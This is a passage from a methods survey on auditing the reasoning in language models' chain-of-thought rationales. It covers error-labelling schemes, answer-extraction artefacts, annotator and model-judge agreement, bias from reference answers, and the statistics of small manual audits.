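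The next table compares all the schemes, including whether they register a rationale that does not support its answer.

| Scheme | Unit | Categories | Registers redundancy? | Registers lack of support? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kojima and colleagues | Rationale | Correct or incorrect chain; four kinds of mistake for wrong answers | Only as an unnecessary step in arithmetic | Not separately |
| Golovneva and colleagues (ROSCOE) | Step and rationale | Nine error types | Yes, as redundancy or repetition | Partly, as a missing step or incoherence |
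| Jacovi and colleagues (REVEAL) | Step | Relevance, step type, attribution, logical correctness | Irrelevant steps only, and not as an error | Yes, unless an earlier inference was wrong |
| Tyagi and colleagues, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues | Link | Five combinations, with more specific causes | Restatements only, and not as an error | Yes, if a sentence states the answer |
| Lee and Hockenmaier | Step | Groundedness, validity, coherence, utility | Yes, as low utility | Yes, under coherence or validity |
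| He and colleagues | Section | Strategy shift, usefulness, correctness, reflection; 23 error types | Yes, as low usefulness or redundancy | Partly, as a consistency or summary error |

No scheme has a label for a vacuous rationale. If the answer is right, such a rationale could receive no error labels under most of the schemes, so a low error rate is not evidence that rationales tell readers anything new.

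### When one error leads to another

Under REVEAL's rules, the logical correctness of any inference after an incorrect one is undefined. This avoids having to decide what follows from a false result, and it stops one mistake from counting several times. But it also hides new mistakes, such as 17 ÷ 32 = 6 in the cupcake rationale, which would be wrong even if 17 had been right. Even with this rule, an invalid earlier inference was a factor in 29% of the logical steps on which annotators could not agree.

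Tyagi and colleagues and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues instead keep labelling and mark inherited errors as such. This preserves more information if annotators can tell whether a wrong conclusion came from its premise or from a new mistake. He and colleagues mark every section that contains an error, but only the first error within it. These choices affect how good an error detector appears. On He and colleagues' traces, GPT-4-turbo identified the first error in 57% of cases and at least one error in 69%.

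A single mistake can also fit more than one label. A false statement in one of He and colleagues' traces could be a factual error, a premise error or a hallucination. Tyagi and colleagues give their model judge an order of preference for such cases. This makes the labels more consistent, but the frequencies then depend on the order, so a category near the bottom will look rare even if it often applies.

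### Errors the model corrects

Suppose a model writes "23 − 20 = 4. No, that's 3. So 3 + 6 = 9." A reader would probably accept this, but under REVEAL's rules the rationale is incorrect because one inference is wrong, and the rules define no label for the correction. Under ROSCOE, the correction might count as a second error, since two steps contradict each other. The premise–conclusion scheme would show a bad step followed by good ones, without connecting them.

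Only He and colleagues have a label for the correction itself. They count a reflection as useful if it leads to the right answer, and they report that about 68% of reflections were useless. But the traces were selected because they probably ended in a wrong answer, so few reflections in them could be useful by that definition, and the figure is weak evidence of how often checking helps in general.

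A model can also reach the right answer and then change it by continuing to calculate. In one MultiArith problem, a restaurant charges $5 for each adult and nothing for children, and a group of 15 includes 8 children. The model correctly worked out that seven adults cost $35, then added the 8 children and answered 43. Kojima and colleagues call this an unnecessary step, an error that accounts for 10% of wrong answers when the prompt has no worked examples. This label is more useful than "redundancy" because it indicates that the model continued after reaching the correct answer.

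### Mistakes in extracting the answer

The cupcake rationale concludes that Megan can make 6 packages, which matches the gold label, yet Kojima and colleagues marked it wrong. After the model writes its rationale, they add a second prompt, "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and a program takes the first number that follows. The rationale contains many errors, but the answer was marked wrong because OPT-13B wrote nothing after this prompt, so there was no number to take.

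Extraction can also produce a right answer when the model has not chosen one. For multiple-choice questions, the program takes the first capital letter. Asked what is necessary for getting in shape, the model answered "B, C, and D", and the program took B, "exercise", which was right. In these cases the model failed to narrow its answer to one option, and the first one it listed happened to be correct. Kojima and colleagues report that this was the main pattern among right answers with incorrect chains. The 22% in their table therefore depends partly on the program. A stricter rule would have marked many of these answers wrong, lowering both the model's accuracy and its share of right answers with faulty reasoning.

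Length limits cause similar trouble. In another MultiArith problem, the model was still setting up the algebra when it reached the limit, and its answer was wrong. Kojima and colleagues put this error under "other", along with misread questions, although the remedy for a cut-off chain is a higher limit.

Annotators can avoid most of this confusion by recording the rationale's own conclusion, the extracted answer and the gold label separately. In the cupcake example, the rationale's conclusion and the gold label are both 6, but there is no extracted answer. In the example about getting in shape, the rationale concludes with three options, while the extracted answer and the gold label are both B.

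## How reliable human annotators and model judges are

The measured error rate for a set of rationales depends on who labels them. To check the labels, researchers usually have two or more people label the same rationales independently and measure how often their labels match. They then compare a model judge's labels with the human labels.

### Agreement and chance

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items to which both annotators give the same label. This can mislead, because two people who label at random will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

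κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. Krippendorff's alpha is α = 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. With two annotators it is usually close to kappa, but it also works with more annotators, missing labels and ordered scales.

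Suppose two annotators each check 100 rationales for flaws (the numbers are invented):

| | Flaws rare | Flaws common |
|---|---|---|
| Both find a flaw | 0 | 48 |
| Only the first annotator does | 2 | 2 |
| Only the second annotator does | 2 | 2 |
| Neither does | 96 | 48 |
| Percentage agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Agreement from chance alone | 96.08% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.02 | 0.92 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.02 | 0.92 |

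When flaws are rare, two annotators each mark 98% of the rationales as sound. By chance, they would both say "sound" in 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.04% of cases and both say "flawed" in another 0.04%, for a total of 96.08%. Their actual agreement is no higher than that.

Statisticians call high agreement with low kappa a paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends Gwet's AC1 instead of kappa when one label accounts for more than 60% of cases. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, a study of personality disorder diagnoses, one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565 but an AC1 of 0.757.

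However, the low kappa seems right if the goal is to find flaws, because the annotators flagged four rationales between them and did not agree on any. AC1 would be 0.96, and *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* likewise finds that AC1 stays close to percentage agreement when annotators agree on only one of the two labels. But kappa is unstable when flaws are rare. If both annotators had found the same three additional flaws, agreement would still be 96% but kappa would be 0.58. It is therefore best to publish all four counts from the two-by-two table as well as any single statistic.

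Agreement can be low even when neither label is rare. When crowdworkers judged whether GPT-3's commonsense explanations added new information, about 55% of the answers were "yes" but alpha was only 0.09, so the crowdworkers really did disagree.

Annotators can also agree with each other and still be wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 rationales contain a flaw, and both annotators flag only the same three of them. Kappa is 1.00, but each annotator has found only 30% of the flaws. This is likely when annotators have the same gaps in their knowledge. For example, two people who believe that light spoils mushrooms would both accept the darkness rationale.

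### Five hundred labels and four prompts

Jia and Mu were unusually careful in checking their labels. They used three labels for what a model does after a planted error: silent bypass, self-correction and error propagation. A keyword rule labelled the clear cases, and a model judge, Claude Haiku, labelled the rest. Two annotators with machine-learning knowledge then labelled 500 of Gemma's continuations without seeing the existing labels or talking to each other. In at least 300 of the 500, the judge's label depended on the wording of its prompt, so the sample was harder to label than a random one.

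The annotators agreed on 97.4% of the items (kappa 0.93), and they always agreed on whether the error had propagated (kappa 1.00). Jia and Mu's original labels matched the annotators' consensus on propagation for 96.2% of items, but matched it on all three categories for only 76.0%. Agreement on the three categories was 73.9% for the items that the judge had decided.

Most of the mismatches went in one direction. Of 119 continuations originally labeled self-corrections, the annotators labeled 86 as silent bypasses. The mismatch probably arose because the prompt told the judge to also count a continuation as a self-correction if the model used the right value without mentioning the error. The self-correction rate of 36.3% for Gemma on MMLU is therefore probably too high.

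Jia and Mu also had the judge relabel all 15,336 continuations in which the error had not propagated, using four prompts. The share labeled as silent bypasses ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the prompt. Labels from the prompt with the highest share matched the annotators' labels on 84% of items, compared with 63% for the original prompt and 20% for the prompt with the lowest share.

Two people with written criteria and worked examples could consistently distinguish a bypass from a self-correction, so the distinction is evidently clear enough to use. But small changes to a model judge's prompt can change the definition it applies. A rate from a model judge means little unless researchers publish the prompt and check the judge's labels against human labels.

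The propagation label is much more stable because the annotators had to use it whenever the final answer was wrong. The kappa of 1.00 therefore mainly shows that two people can tell whether an answer is right. The four prompts also could not change the propagation rate, because Jia and Mu relabelled only the other continuations. Even this label was wrong when a program misread the answer. In a sample of 35 BIG-Bench Hard continuations that Jia and Mu had labelled as propagation, the annotators found that 14 had the right answer. In most of these, the program had mistaken a stray letter "A" for the model's choice.

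In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a pilot study of physics solutions. Six annotators labelled 18 solutions, and pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% on whether the solution contained an error. They named the same step as the first error only 43% of the time, or 64% if a difference of one step counted as agreement. The annotators also judged coherence, but 92% of those judgments were identical, so they barely distinguished one solution from another. Yeadon and colleagues dropped that label, along with one for the type of error.

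These two studies suggest that a label can be relied on if it refers to something observable, such as whether the answer matches the gold label or whether the text mentions the planted error. Claims about which step went wrong, or whether the model detected a mistake, need a stricter definition and a separate check.

### The pull of a right answer

A grader who knows that an answer is right may look less carefully at the reasoning. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested this with 1,001 mathematics solutions that have a right answer but flawed reasoning. They started from correct solutions and introduced four kinds of flaw:

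- removing a premise from the question, so that the solution relies on a number from nowhere
- removing an essential step
- shuffling the steps
- replacing the argument with a circular one

Nine models and 195 people graded solutions from 0 to 3, where 3 meant no flaws. A grade below 3 counted as detecting the flaw. The graders also solved problems and graded two sets of control solutions.

| Task | People | Models |
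|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | 80.8% | 94.7% or more |
| Grading sound reasoning with a right answer | 83.1% | 90.5% or more |
| Grading flawed reasoning with a wrong answer | 80.3% | 97.4% or more |
| Grading flawed reasoning with a right answer | 74.5% | 25.2% (OpenAI's o1) to 83.4% (Claude Fable 5) |

The models were much better than people at solving the problems, but most were worse at noticing flawed reasoning behind a correct answer. In one problem, a boy had 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. A circular solution cited a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and asserted that there must be 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave this solution full marks and credited it with the equation t + 2t = 60, which it did not contain.

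The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The people graded only elementary problems based on GSM8K, while the models also graded solutions from a harder set, on which they did worse. Some of the flaws are also debatable. In one problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The damaged solution calculates that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then correctly gives the distance between the stops as 25 miles without writing 40 − 15. DeepSeek-R1 gave it full marks on the grounds that the student must have done the subtraction mentally. A strict grader should deduct something, since the subtraction is half of the problem, but a lenient reader could easily fill the gap. People were close to chance on missing steps as well, and none of the six sample gradings in their instructions included an example of one.

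Models trained to judge solutions had the same weakness. One that scores each step caught 93.8% of flawed solutions with wrong answers, but only 67.8% of flawed solutions with right answers. Sun, Yeo and colleagues suggest that its training may be partly responsible. Developers often label a step by having another model continue from it and counting how often that model reaches the right answer. A strong model can repair a gap and still reach the right answer, so the faulty step gets a good label.

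To test whether the answer affected the verdict, they took solutions that four open models had wrongly accepted and increased each final answer by one, leaving the reasoning unchanged. The models then rejected 50% to 87% of these solutions. Replacing only the models' internal representation of the answer had a similar effect. The models were right to reject solutions with wrong answers, but they should already have rejected them for their flawed reasoning.

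How much a believable conclusion sways a model's judgment depends on the task and the model. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compares how well 14 models judged short arguments when logic agreed with intuition and when the two conflicted. The difference was under 2 percentage points for the best models but as high as 46.9 for weaker ones.

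### Giving the grader the answer

Researchers often give judges the reference answer. In their main study, Yeadon and colleagues tested whether this helps judges check the reasoning or only the conclusion. They collected 237 solutions by three models to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Of the solutions, 130 had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but an error in the reasoning. Eight models graded them, first without the reference answer and then with an answer they were told was correct. One of the eight, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had also written a third of the solutions.

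The main score was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of flawed solutions that a grader flags and the share of sound solutions that it passes. Guessing gives 0.5. When graders were given the correct answer, their mean score rose from 0.64 to 0.80. But a program that ignored the reasoning and flagged every solution with a wrong final answer would have scored 0.89, while missing all 24 flawed solutions with right answers.

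The improvement came mostly from solutions with wrong answers, where the share that graders flagged rose by 30 percentage points. On the 24 flawed solutions with right answers, the share flagged fell by 8 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 3, so the experiment doesn't establish that the answer made graders worse at finding these flaws, but it also gives no sign that the answer helped.

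A second experiment gives stronger evidence because it kept the solutions the same and changed only the answer presented as correct. When seven of the graders received a solution's own wrong answer as the reference, they flagged the solution 66 percentage points less often than with the true answer, and 39 points less often than with no answer. In 177 cases, a grader without a reference answer had correctly identified the first wrong step. Given the solution's wrong answer as the reference, the grader passed the same solution in 98 of those cases, compared with 2 when given the true answer.

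The graders also reported errors that did not exist. When given a false reference answer that conflicted with a sound solution, they flagged the solution 58 percentage points more often than when given the true answer. In 83% of these additional cases, they blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning instead of the conclusion. False reference answers also misled stronger models. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of wrong solutions when it had no reference answer, but only 19% when it had a false one that matched the solution.

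Reference answers can also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely examined 99 of the physics questions and judged 16 of the official answers to be wrong or physically defective. A grader relying on the answer key could therefore approve both the answer and the reasoning of a model that makes the same mistake.

The result for the 24 flawed solutions is less certain. The lead author had to settle the label for 16 of them, and only two contained an error that undermined the argument for the answer. Most of the others had a mistake in a side remark, an abandoned approach or a calculation that did not affect the result. A grader who passed these solutions may have been too lenient without badly misjudging whether the argument worked.

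A complete reference solution might help a judge more than the final answer alone, because the judge can also compare intermediate results. *Cliff* (2026), which trains models using the first mistake in a solution, gives its judge a reference solution that has passed an automatic check. With this reference, the judge's accuracy exceeds 90%, and the judge locates the first error to within about three sentences on average. An incorrect reference solution makes the judge less accurate and worse at locating the error.

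### Whether different scores measure different things

Pathak and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score rationales from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality. They use "faithfulness" to mean consistency and logic within the text. Across 54 combinations of model and benchmark, the average scores for faithfulness, coherence and utility had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with one another. Factuality correlated only 0.35 to 0.61 with the other three.

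These correlations are between models' average scores, so they don't show that the three scores are interchangeable for a single rationale. If some models are better than others at everything, their averages will rise together even if one rationale is coherent but useless and another is useful but badly organised. For ranking models, though, the three scores are nearly interchangeable, and faithfulness alone produced almost the same ranking as all four scores together, with a correlation of 0.994.

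The judge may still not separate the three. Its instructions tell it to deduct points for "logical leaps without justification" under faithfulness and for "missing connecting logic" under coherence, so one missing step could lower both scores. The judge also gives all four scores in a single response, so an overall impression could affect each of them. It sees the correct answer too, which could pull several scores in the same direction.

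The human check does not establish that the judge is reliable. Ten people scored 50 rationales each, and the judge was within one point of them on 78% of scores. Two people choosing at random from a five-point scale would be within one point of each other 52% of the time, and more often if most scores were high. Only one person scored each rationale, so there is no measure of agreement between people. The annotators also saw the correct answer, so they may have shared the judge's bias.

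A better test would be to introduce one flaw at a time and check which scores fall. Some of Pathak and colleagues' examples come close to this. When Phi-4-Reasoning repeated itself at length, its rationales still scored 5 for factuality but 2 or below for faithfulness and utility. The judge can therefore distinguish factual errors from other faults. The evidence that it can tell those other faults apart is weak, so the other three scores are best treated as one for now.

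### Long and expert-level rationales

Longer rationales take more work to check and produce more false alarms. If a grader has a 2% chance of wrongly flagging each sound step, independently of the others, a sound rationale with 10 steps has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, and one with 200 steps has a 98% chance. When Yeadon and colleagues showed graders one step at a time, with the later steps hidden, balanced accuracy was 0.61, compared with 0.64 for whole solutions. One of the weaker graders flagged about 82% of the sound solutions.

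Fewer people can check the steps when problems require expert knowledge. Yeadon and colleagues had enough physicists to label only 174 of their 237 solutions. They compared these labels with labels from a debate between two models. The two sets agreed on whether a solution contained an error in 79% of cases. When both named the step with the error, they named the same step in 51% of cases. Expert labels for such problems are therefore a fallible standard too.

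Programs can take over some of the checking. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* could check every step because its problems were artificial, but in ordinary mathematics and physics a program can still redo the arithmetic. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark based on research in theoretical physics, records each step's premises, its result, and the earlier steps it depends on. This exposes missing steps and shows which later results need rechecking after a correction. *PHYRD* also uses numerical tests, which can disprove a general claim but not prove it. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but not for n = 40, where it equals 41 × 41.

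Blind marking addresses a different problem, the influence of the reference answer on graders. Researchers can record a grader's verdict on the reasoning before revealing the answer. It is important to keep this first verdict. When Yeadon and colleagues let graders revise their verdicts after seeing the true answer, the graders newly flagged 94% of the solutions with wrong answers that they had previously passed, but only 18% of the flawed solutions with right answers. They also withdrew some correct flags from flawed solutions with right answers.

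PHYRD uses blind solving to check the reference as well. A solver attempts each problem without access to the internal checks, and reviewers compare the attempt with the reference solution. A disagreement may be due to a solver's mistake, ambiguous wording or a faulty reference.

A grader who is not shown the reference answer still sees the rationale's conclusion. If the grader can solve the problem, they may notice that the conclusion is right and read the steps less critically, as the models did with elementary mathematics. This is less likely if the grader cannot solve the problem, but they will also find it harder to recognise a wrong step.

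## How much a small manual audit can show

In a manual audit, people read and mark a sample of rationales, often only fifty or a hundred. Even a careful grader can learn little from a sample that is too small or covers the wrong cases. In an influential early audit, Wei and colleagues read 100 rationales that Google's 137-billion-parameter LaMDA model had written for GSM8K problems. They drew 50 at random from those with right answers and 50 from those with wrong answers.

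### Counting the flawed rationales

In the main text, Wei and colleagues report that 48 of the 50 rationales with right answers were logically and mathematically correct, and that the other two reached the answer by coincidence. The appendix of the latest version reports only one coincidence, plus five rationales with minor imperfections, but the caption above its examples mentions seven imperfect cases, of which six are printed. Most likely, they raised the number of coincidences from one to two, which would bring the total to seven, and did not update the appendix everywhere. In the first version, from January 2022, they reported one coincidence in both the main text and the appendix. In the conference version, they thank a reader for pointing out a mistake in the original error analysis, but they don't specify the mistake.

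These are the six printed cases:

| Problem | What the model wrote | Label in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| A third of 36 penguins go swimming and another third go into a cave. How many are left sunbathing? | Calculates 12 and 12, then answers 12 without subtracting | Correct by chance |
| Windows in two houses | Gives totals for both houses as the number "in each house" | Underspecified statements |
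| A brother's age in three years | Adds his sister's age in three years, which nobody asked for | Unrelated statement |
| Petrol with 20 cents cashback a gallon | 20 × 10 = 2 dollars | Imperfect equation |
| A third of 60 elves quit | 60 − 1/3 = 40 | Imperfect equation |
| Of 40 pieces of pie, 14 remain. How many did the guests take? | The guests ate 14 and 26 were left, so the answer is 26 | Inverted semantics |

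The number of flawed rationales depends on what counts as a flaw. Counting only lucky answers gives one or two. Counting every rationale with a literally false statement gives at least four, because the rationales about windows, petrol, elves and pies each contain one. According to the pie rationale, the guests ate 14 pieces, which supports the wrong answer. Counting every imperfection gives seven, so the flaw rate for the same 50 rationales ranges from 2% to 14%.

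For the wrong answers, Wei and colleagues asked what change would make each rationale correct.

| Change needed | Example of the error | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the arithmetic ("calculator error") | 3 × 25 × 8 = 300 | 4 (8%) |
| Correct the numbers in an equation ("symbol mapping error") | To find a year's working hours, multiplies 15 hours a week by a $30 wage instead of by 50 weeks | 8 (16%) |
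| Add one step | Finds that two recipes have 20 and 40 instructions, but answers 40 instead of 60 | 11 (22%) |
| Rewrite much of the rationale | Answers that 30 of 110 coins are gold, when there are 30 more gold coins than silver | 27 (54%) |

The top three rows add up to 23 rationales, or 46%, which Wei and colleagues describe as almost correct. Nearly all of the other 27 involved some misunderstanding of the problem, and eight of them were also incoherent. The penguin and recipe rationales both stop one step too early, and one answer was right and the other wrong only because of the numbers in the problems.

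### What two flaws in fifty can rule out

If an audit were repeated on many samples, about 95% of the resulting 95% confidence intervals would contain the true rate. For 2 flaws in 50, the exact method gives an interval of 0.5% to 14%. Doubling the sample narrows the interval only moderately, to 1% to 10% for 4 flaws in 100.

Based on the 23 almost correct rationales, minor errors could explain 33% to 60% of LaMDA's wrong answers, according to the Wilson method, which suits small samples. The estimates for the smaller categories are even less certain relative to their size. Calculator errors could account for 3% to 19% of wrong answers and missing steps for 13% to 35%. If the two were equally common, a split at least as uneven as the observed 4 to 11 would occur about 12% of the time, so the audit does not establish which is more common.

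A small audit that finds no flaws can't rule out a low flaw rate. If the true flaw rate is p, the chance of finding none in n rationales is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Finding no flaws in 50 rationales is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, and finding none in 100 with a rate of up to about 3%.

A likelihood ratio compares two possible rates directly, by dividing the probability of the result under one rate by its probability under the other.

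| True flaw rate | Chance of exactly 2 flaws in 50 | How strongly the result favours 4% over this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.6% | About 4 to 1 |
| 4% | 27.6% | – |
| 8% | 14.3% | About 2 to 1 |
| 15% | 1.1% | About 24 to 1 |
| 30% | 0.0004% | About 68,000 to 1 |

The audit is therefore overwhelming evidence against a flaw rate of 30%, at least for this model, these problems and this definition of a flaw. But it can hardly distinguish 4% from 8%, a difference that would matter to anyone planning to train another model on the rationales.

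Comparing two models takes many more rationales. Suppose flaws occur in 5% of one model's rationales and 10% of another's, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number they need from each model is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.05² ≈ 432

and a slightly more careful formula gives 435. With only 50 from each model, a rate of 5% would have to be compared with one of about 24% for the same chance of success.

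### Recent advice on small samples

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends that developers plan tests of language models this way. In one example, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points between two models takes 969 questions, so Miller suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000. Giving both models the same questions reduces the number required, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. An audit of right answers gets only part of this benefit, because it can pair two models' rationales only on questions that both answered correctly.

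Miller also warns against treating related items as independent. Accounting for the grouping of questions tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. Similarly, an audit that labels ten steps in each of fifty rationales does not have 500 independent observations, because a model that has misread the problem may get several steps wrong for the same reason.

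For a single rate, Miller recommends the textbook interval, which relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of a large sample has an approximately bell-shaped distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this approximation is unsafe below a few hundred items. They simulated tests of between 3 and 100 questions with known true accuracies. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either Wilson intervals or Bayesian ones that start by treating every rate as equally likely. They consider the exact method reliable but its intervals wider than necessary.

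| Method | 95% interval for 2 flaws in 50 |
|---|---|
| Central limit theorem | −1.4% to 9.4% |
| Wilson | 1.1% to 13.5% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely at the start | 1.2% to 13.5% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0.5% to 13.7% |

The textbook interval includes impossible negative rates, and its upper limit is too low. It is even worse when a sample contains no flaws, because it then runs from 0% to 0%. If the true rate is 4%, 13% of samples of 50 contain no flaws, and the interval includes the true rate only about 87% of the time.

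The simulations drew the true accuracies from the same flat distribution that the Bayesian method assumes, which could favour that method. To check this, Bowyer and colleagues also simulated models that were mostly good or mostly bad, and the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the textbook ones. Their advice seems clearly right for an audit of rare flaws. Miller's advice works well for the large tests it is mainly meant for, and the two methods give nearly the same interval for 23 in 50.

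### What the interval leaves out

All of these intervals account only for random sampling error. They apply to rationales like those in the sample, which one model from 2022 wrote for school mathematics problems it answered correctly when prompted with eight worked examples. They don't show whether the result would hold for another model, a harder task or a different prompt.

Selecting right answers also selects easier problems. LaMDA solved only 14.3% of GSM8K, so the 50 rationales mostly show how it reasoned on problems it could solve. If the sample came from the 1,319 test problems, there were about 189 right answers. Reading all of them would have removed the sampling error for that test set, but not other sources of error.

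Wei and colleagues were also judging a method they had proposed, and the appendix gives only one set of labels. A reader who hopes the method works may be quicker to call a false equation "imperfect", though this is not evidence that they were biased. Labels from a second, independent reader would have made it easier to assess the boundary between a flaw and an imperfection.

They also chose the categories for wrong answers after reading the rationales. This is a sensible way to find categories, but they then fit the sample unusually well, and another 50 rationales might need different ones. Researchers can reduce the problem by developing the categories on one half of a sample and counting how often each occurs in the other half.

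*Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions* (2023) illustrates how much the definition of correct reasoning matters. Its analysis of commonsense questions counts reasoning as correct if the words of the right answer appear anywhere in the chain of thought, so a rationale can pass without giving any reason for the answer. The study leaves GSM8K out of this analysis because it was unclear what would count as sound reasoning there.

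### Correcting for missed flaws

Readers also miss flaws. In the first version of their paper, Wei and colleagues presented the pie rationale as a correct chain of thought, and they later moved it to the imperfect cases. If they missed the reversal in an example they chose to print, they may have missed other flaws.

The standard correction needs two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of flawed rationales that the reader flags, and specificity is the share of sound ones that the reader passes. The false-alarm rate is 1 minus the specificity. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which statisticians developed in 1978, is then

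true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

If readers catch half of the flaws and raise no false alarms, an observed rate of 4% means a true rate of 0.04 / 0.5 = 8%. If they also wrongly flag 2% of sound rationales, the estimate falls to about 4%, and with a false-alarm rate of 4% it falls to zero. When flaws are rare, a small false-alarm rate can distort the estimate as much as a high miss rate. Auditors can keep false alarms low by rereading everything they flag, which takes little time when they flag two rationales in 50. Missed flaws are harder to correct because auditors don't know which of the other 48 to reread.

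Planting known flaws among the rationales gives an estimate of the reader's sensitivity, but a small test of the reader is as uncertain as a small audit. If a reader catches 5 of 10 planted flaws, the 95% interval for sensitivity is 19% to 81%, so an observed rate of 4% could mean a true rate anywhere from 5% to 21%. This range does not include the sampling error in the 4%.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) includes both kinds of uncertainty in a study where GPT-5.4 judged whether points from reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. If it called 10% of new pairs similar, the corrected figure would be about 8%. The study calculates an interval by repeatedly redrawing the papers, the sensitivity and the specificity.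 The correction assumes the same error rates for all 65,704 pairs, as the paper acknowledges. This assumption is doubtful for rationales, since flaws in long or difficult ones are probably easier to miss.

The correction fails when a grader finds nothing, because the formula then gives an estimate of zero or less. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model judge reported no defects in a batch of conversations with transaction agents, although human reviewers confirmed 23. According to the same study, a sensitivity measured for types of defect cannot accurately correct a rate per conversational turn, because the units differ. For the same reason, the share of faulty steps that readers catch cannot correct a rate for whole rationales.

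Scores from model judges need the same correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a judge that accepts 90% of correct responses and 30% of incorrect ones. With this judge, a model that was always wrong would score 30%, and one that was always right would score 90%.

### From two halves to all outputs

Wei and colleagues read equal numbers of right and wrong answers from LaMDA, but the model did not produce them in equal numbers. Combining the two groups gives 52 faulty rationales in 100, a rate that describes only the sample. Estimating the rate for all of LaMDA's outputs requires weighting each group's rate by how often LaMDA gave that kind of answer.

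| Kind of rationale | Calculation | Share of all outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound rationale | 14.3% × 96% | 13.7% |
| Right answer by coincidence | 14.3% × 4% | 0.6% |
| Wrong answer, almost correct rationale | 85.7% × 46% | 39.4% |
| Wrong answer, major errors | 85.7% × 54% | 46.3% |

The model wrote a sound rationale and got the answer right on 13.7% of all problems, so about 86% of the rationales were faulty. This is compatible with the other headline result, that 96% of right answers had sound rationales, because the 96% covers only the problems the model got right.

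The table also shows that fewer than 1 in 100 of the faulty rationales, which made up 86.3% of the total, led to the right answer. That is plausible for problems where the answer can be any number, because a lucky answer is unlikely. Wei and colleagues suggest this is why so few correct answers had flawed rationales, and note that luck is much more likely in multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions.

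Suppose LaMDA reasoned as well as before, but each problem had five options and a faulty rationale led to the right one a fifth of the time. Sound rationales would still produce right answers to 13.7% of the problems, and faulty ones would produce right answers to another 17.3%. The share of right answers that came with faulty rationales would rise from 4% to 56%. Luck probably accounts for many of LaMDA's right answers on AQuA, a set of algebra problems with five options, because it scored 20.6% there with a chain of thought, about what guessing would achieve.

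### Why higher rates need not contradict the audit

Later studies report much higher rates, such as 22% in Kojima and colleagues' sample of commonsense answers and 31.6% for the hardest artificial problems in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since two samples of 50 from models with the same flaw rate would be as far apart as 2 and 11 flawed rationales only about 1.5% of the time. But the studies also differ in the model, the task and the definition of a flaw, so all the rates could be right.

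The rate can depend on the kind of answer. Kojima and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and a program that sometimes picked the right option for the model. Difficulty also affects the rate, since the artificial problems with the high rate had more steps than any the model had trained on. The strictness of the check can also make a large difference. A program that checks every equation would reject 60 − 1/3 = 40, and a rate based on false statements would be at least 8% for Wei and colleagues' own sample.

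Studies also calculate percentages from different totals. *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2023) sorts ChatGPT's chains of thought for a language inference task. About 14.5% were clear and correct, 9.1% reached the right label through reasoning too vague to judge, and 23.6% reached it through wrong reasoning. These appear to be shares of all the chains, including those with wrong labels. If so, wrong reasoning led to 50% of the right answers, which is the figure to compare with Wei and colleagues' 4%.

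Still, 4% is not a safe estimate for a current model. Today's models solve many far harder problems that LaMDA could never have solved, and the audit provides no information about the reasoning behind those answers.

### A sample designed to contain mistakes

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, present BIG-Bench Mistake, a dataset of chains of thought that Google's model PaLM 2 generated for five artificial tasks. For four of the tasks, they chose 255 chains with wrong answers and 45 with right ones. This mixture gave annotators, whose time was limited, more mistakes to find and fewer correct steps to read. They included some chains with right answers because those chains might also contain mistakes, and because they wanted examples of correct steps near the end of a chain.

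At least three people marked the first mistake in each chain, with almost perfect agreement. The published totals do not give the number of chains that contain a mistake but reach the right answer. That number must be at least 39 if 294 of 300 chains contain a mistake and only 255 have wrong answers.

| Task | Chains with a mistake, of 300 | Fewest right answers with a mistake, of 45 |
|---|---|---|
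| Logical deduction | 294 | 39 (87%) |
| Word sorting | 266 | 11 (24%) |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 260 | 5 (11%) |
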